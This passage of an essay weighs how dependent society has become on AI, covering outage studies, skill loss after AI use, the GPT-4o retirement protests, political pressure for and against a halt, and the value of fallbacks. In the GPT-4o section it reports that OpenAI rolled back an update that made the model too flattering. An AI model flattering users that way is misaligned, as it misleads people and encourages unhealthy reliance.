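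Wide use of AI doesn't prove that an economy would struggle without it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and working hours. Most employers in the occupations where chatbots were most useful had adopted them, and workers reported benefits. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. Those two years ended in late 2024, however, and AI agents can now do far more.

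### What happens when AI stops working

On the afternoon of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all failed. More than 35,000 people in the United States reported problems with ChatGPT, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026). Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian news report, remarked that, surprisingly, the world didn't stop. It reported that Claude's problems lasted from 15:23 to 18:16 and ChatGPT's from 16:43 to 18:55, an overlap of about an hour and a half.

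Smaller failures have become common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports a count by the internet-testing company Ookla of days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four leading AI services, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. People often switch to a competitor during these failures. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes users doing this with little difficulty during an earlier ChatGPT outage.

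A few hours without AI is a weak test of dependence because people can wait for it to come back. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to avoid language models for four working days. They worked more slowly, put tasks off and accepted lower standards in their writing, but they also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. Some found asking another person for help embarrassing, although two found people more helpful than AI. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study may therefore have missed the people who would have struggled most.

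Italy had a longer test in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks because of a privacy dispute. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' work. Less experienced developers did better, which suggests that ChatGPT had been holding them back. The result would probably be different now, because AI writes a large share of the code at many companies.

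Whether people keep their skills depends on how they use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews several studies. Call-centre staff who had worked with an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, but in 22.4% afterwards. High-school students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% higher marks in maths practice but 17% lower marks in an exam without it. A version that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

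Practising patent lawyers used AI in a three-month experiment and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed colleagues who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of their scores were either poor or good. AI seemed to help some beginners learn faster, while others seemed to use it instead of learning.

These studies suggest that most people could still work without AI, though more slowly and sometimes less well. Beginners are the main concern, because an experienced worker can relearn an old skill faster than a beginner can learn it for the first time. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that help with one task at a time, so little of it applies to companies that have given whole jobs to AI agents.

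### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show how users can resist losing a model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. On 12 August, chief executive Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o was back (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025).

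*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a fairly small group may have had a large influence. However, Lai didn't count protests in other languages or on other websites.

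OpenAI tried again the next year. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If about 5% of users pay, as Storm reports, roughly one paying user in fifty was still choosing GPT-4o each day. The protests continued, but this time OpenAI didn't bring the model back. An older version remained available to software developers.

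The protest therefore delayed the withdrawal by six months and kept a model with known problems in use. In April 2025, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and the company said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that users' attachment can make later safety changes politically or commercially difficult.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to its subscribers, and a government might be less responsive. User complaints alone could not have restored Fable 5 during its suspension. But GPT-4o's users still had ChatGPT, and most moved to a newer model. Suppressing advanced AI would also remove the replacements, so many more people would probably object.

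### Pressure for and against restraint

Many people would like AI development to slow down. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But neither question asked people to give up AI tools they already used.

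Local opposition to data centres has had more practical effect. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025. That August, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. In December, more than 230 environmental groups called for a national moratorium, and so did Bernie Sanders.

Many of these opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so a company might satisfy them by paying for its own power or building elsewhere. Earlier moratoria ended in similar compromises. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and started again in 2022 with stricter efficiency rules. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin in 2021, and in late 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that let them connect if they provided their own generation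 or storage. These pauses changed how companies built data centres but didn't reduce anyone's dependence on them.

The AI industry is divided. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Wu notes that signatories had to verify their employment. They wanted the ability to slow AI down, a much smaller request than a halt. In contrast, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards.

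AI investment gives governments their own reason to resist a halt. In late 2025, Storm called data-centre construction the main source of growth in the US economy. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Storm considers the boom a bubble that will burst because customers won't pay enough. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. If the bubble did burst, a halt after that would destroy less wealth, because investors would already have lost much of it.

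Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Collingridge thought it made people less willing to question a technology, because they would concentrate on getting ahead with it and stop considering alternatives.

Supporters of restraining AI probably outnumber opponents, but the opponents have more at stake in any particular decision. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the usual pattern, in which a technology's benefits are immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and shared by everyone. A serious accident could change that by making the harm immediate too. Without one, politicians seem more likely to regulate AI than to stop it.

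### What a halt would cost compared with suppression

Supporters of a halt have an easier case to make because people could keep the AI they already have.

| | Halt, with current models running | Full suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday users | Keep their services but miss improvements | Lose their services |
| A scientist who saves seven hours a week | Keeps the seven hours | Loses almost a working day each week |
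| Employers that have cut staff | Can carry on as they are | Have to hire and retrain, or do less |
| Existing data centres | Mostly stay busy running models | Lose most of their AI work |
| Investors | Lose much of the growth they expected | Lose most of their investment in AI |
| Future medicines and other discoveries | Some arrive later or not at all | More arrive late or not at all, because researchers also lose today's tools |

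A halt would mostly deprive people of benefits they haven't received yet. Those benefits may be enormous, especially for someone with a disease that better AI could help cure, but few voters would notice anything specific missing from their lives. Suppression would take something away from more than a billion people at once. Governments that fear dangerous models therefore have a strong political reason to act before anyone trains one, while a halt would still be enough.

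A halt wouldn't stop dependence from growing, though. Many employers haven't yet reorganised their work around today's models, and they could spend years doing so while the models stayed the same. If governments later decided they had to suppress AI, doing so would probably cause more disruption than it would have at the start of the halt.

### What fallbacks could preserve

A society can rely on AI without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate work to AI may still keep the right to make decisions and the means to replace the system. Organisations usually replace one AI system with another, which is enough if a single company fails. Switching to another system would have helped little on 3 September, and it wouldn't help at all if AI were suppressed. Organisations would then need people and ordinary software that could do the essential work.

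Satellite navigation shows how easily a society can lose a fallback. In 2010 the United States shut down Loran-C, a network of radio beacons that some experts wanted to upgrade into a backup for GPS. The government expected to save about $190 million over five years. A 2019 study for a US government agency estimated that losing GPS would cost the country about $1 billion a day. By then Congress had passed a law calling for a new backup by 2020, but the government missed the deadline.

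Skills can be easier to preserve. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006, then resumed within a decade because it worried about attacks on GPS. Workers who use AI could similarly keep in practice by working without it one day a month. A scientist whom AI saves seven hours a week would lose about 17 hours a year, or roughly 1% of their working time. An office worker who saves two hours a week would lose about five. Nobody knows whether one day a month is enough, and it would do little for beginners, who would need proper training without AI or tools like the maths tutor that gave hints.

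Keeping spare staff and old systems would cost much more. This raises Croy's main objection to Collingridge, that flexibility is expensive and nobody can tell how much of it to buy without predicting what will go wrong. Frequent AI outages partly answer this objection, because a hospital or bank needs some way to work without AI for a day even if no government ever suppresses it. Preparing to work without AI for years is harder to justify, so organisations will probably do it only for essential services, if at all.

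Competition also discourages fallbacks, because a company that keeps them has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Governments can correct this by making fallbacks compulsory. Since January 2025 the European Union has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function. But a bank can meet that requirement by planning to move from one AI company to another.
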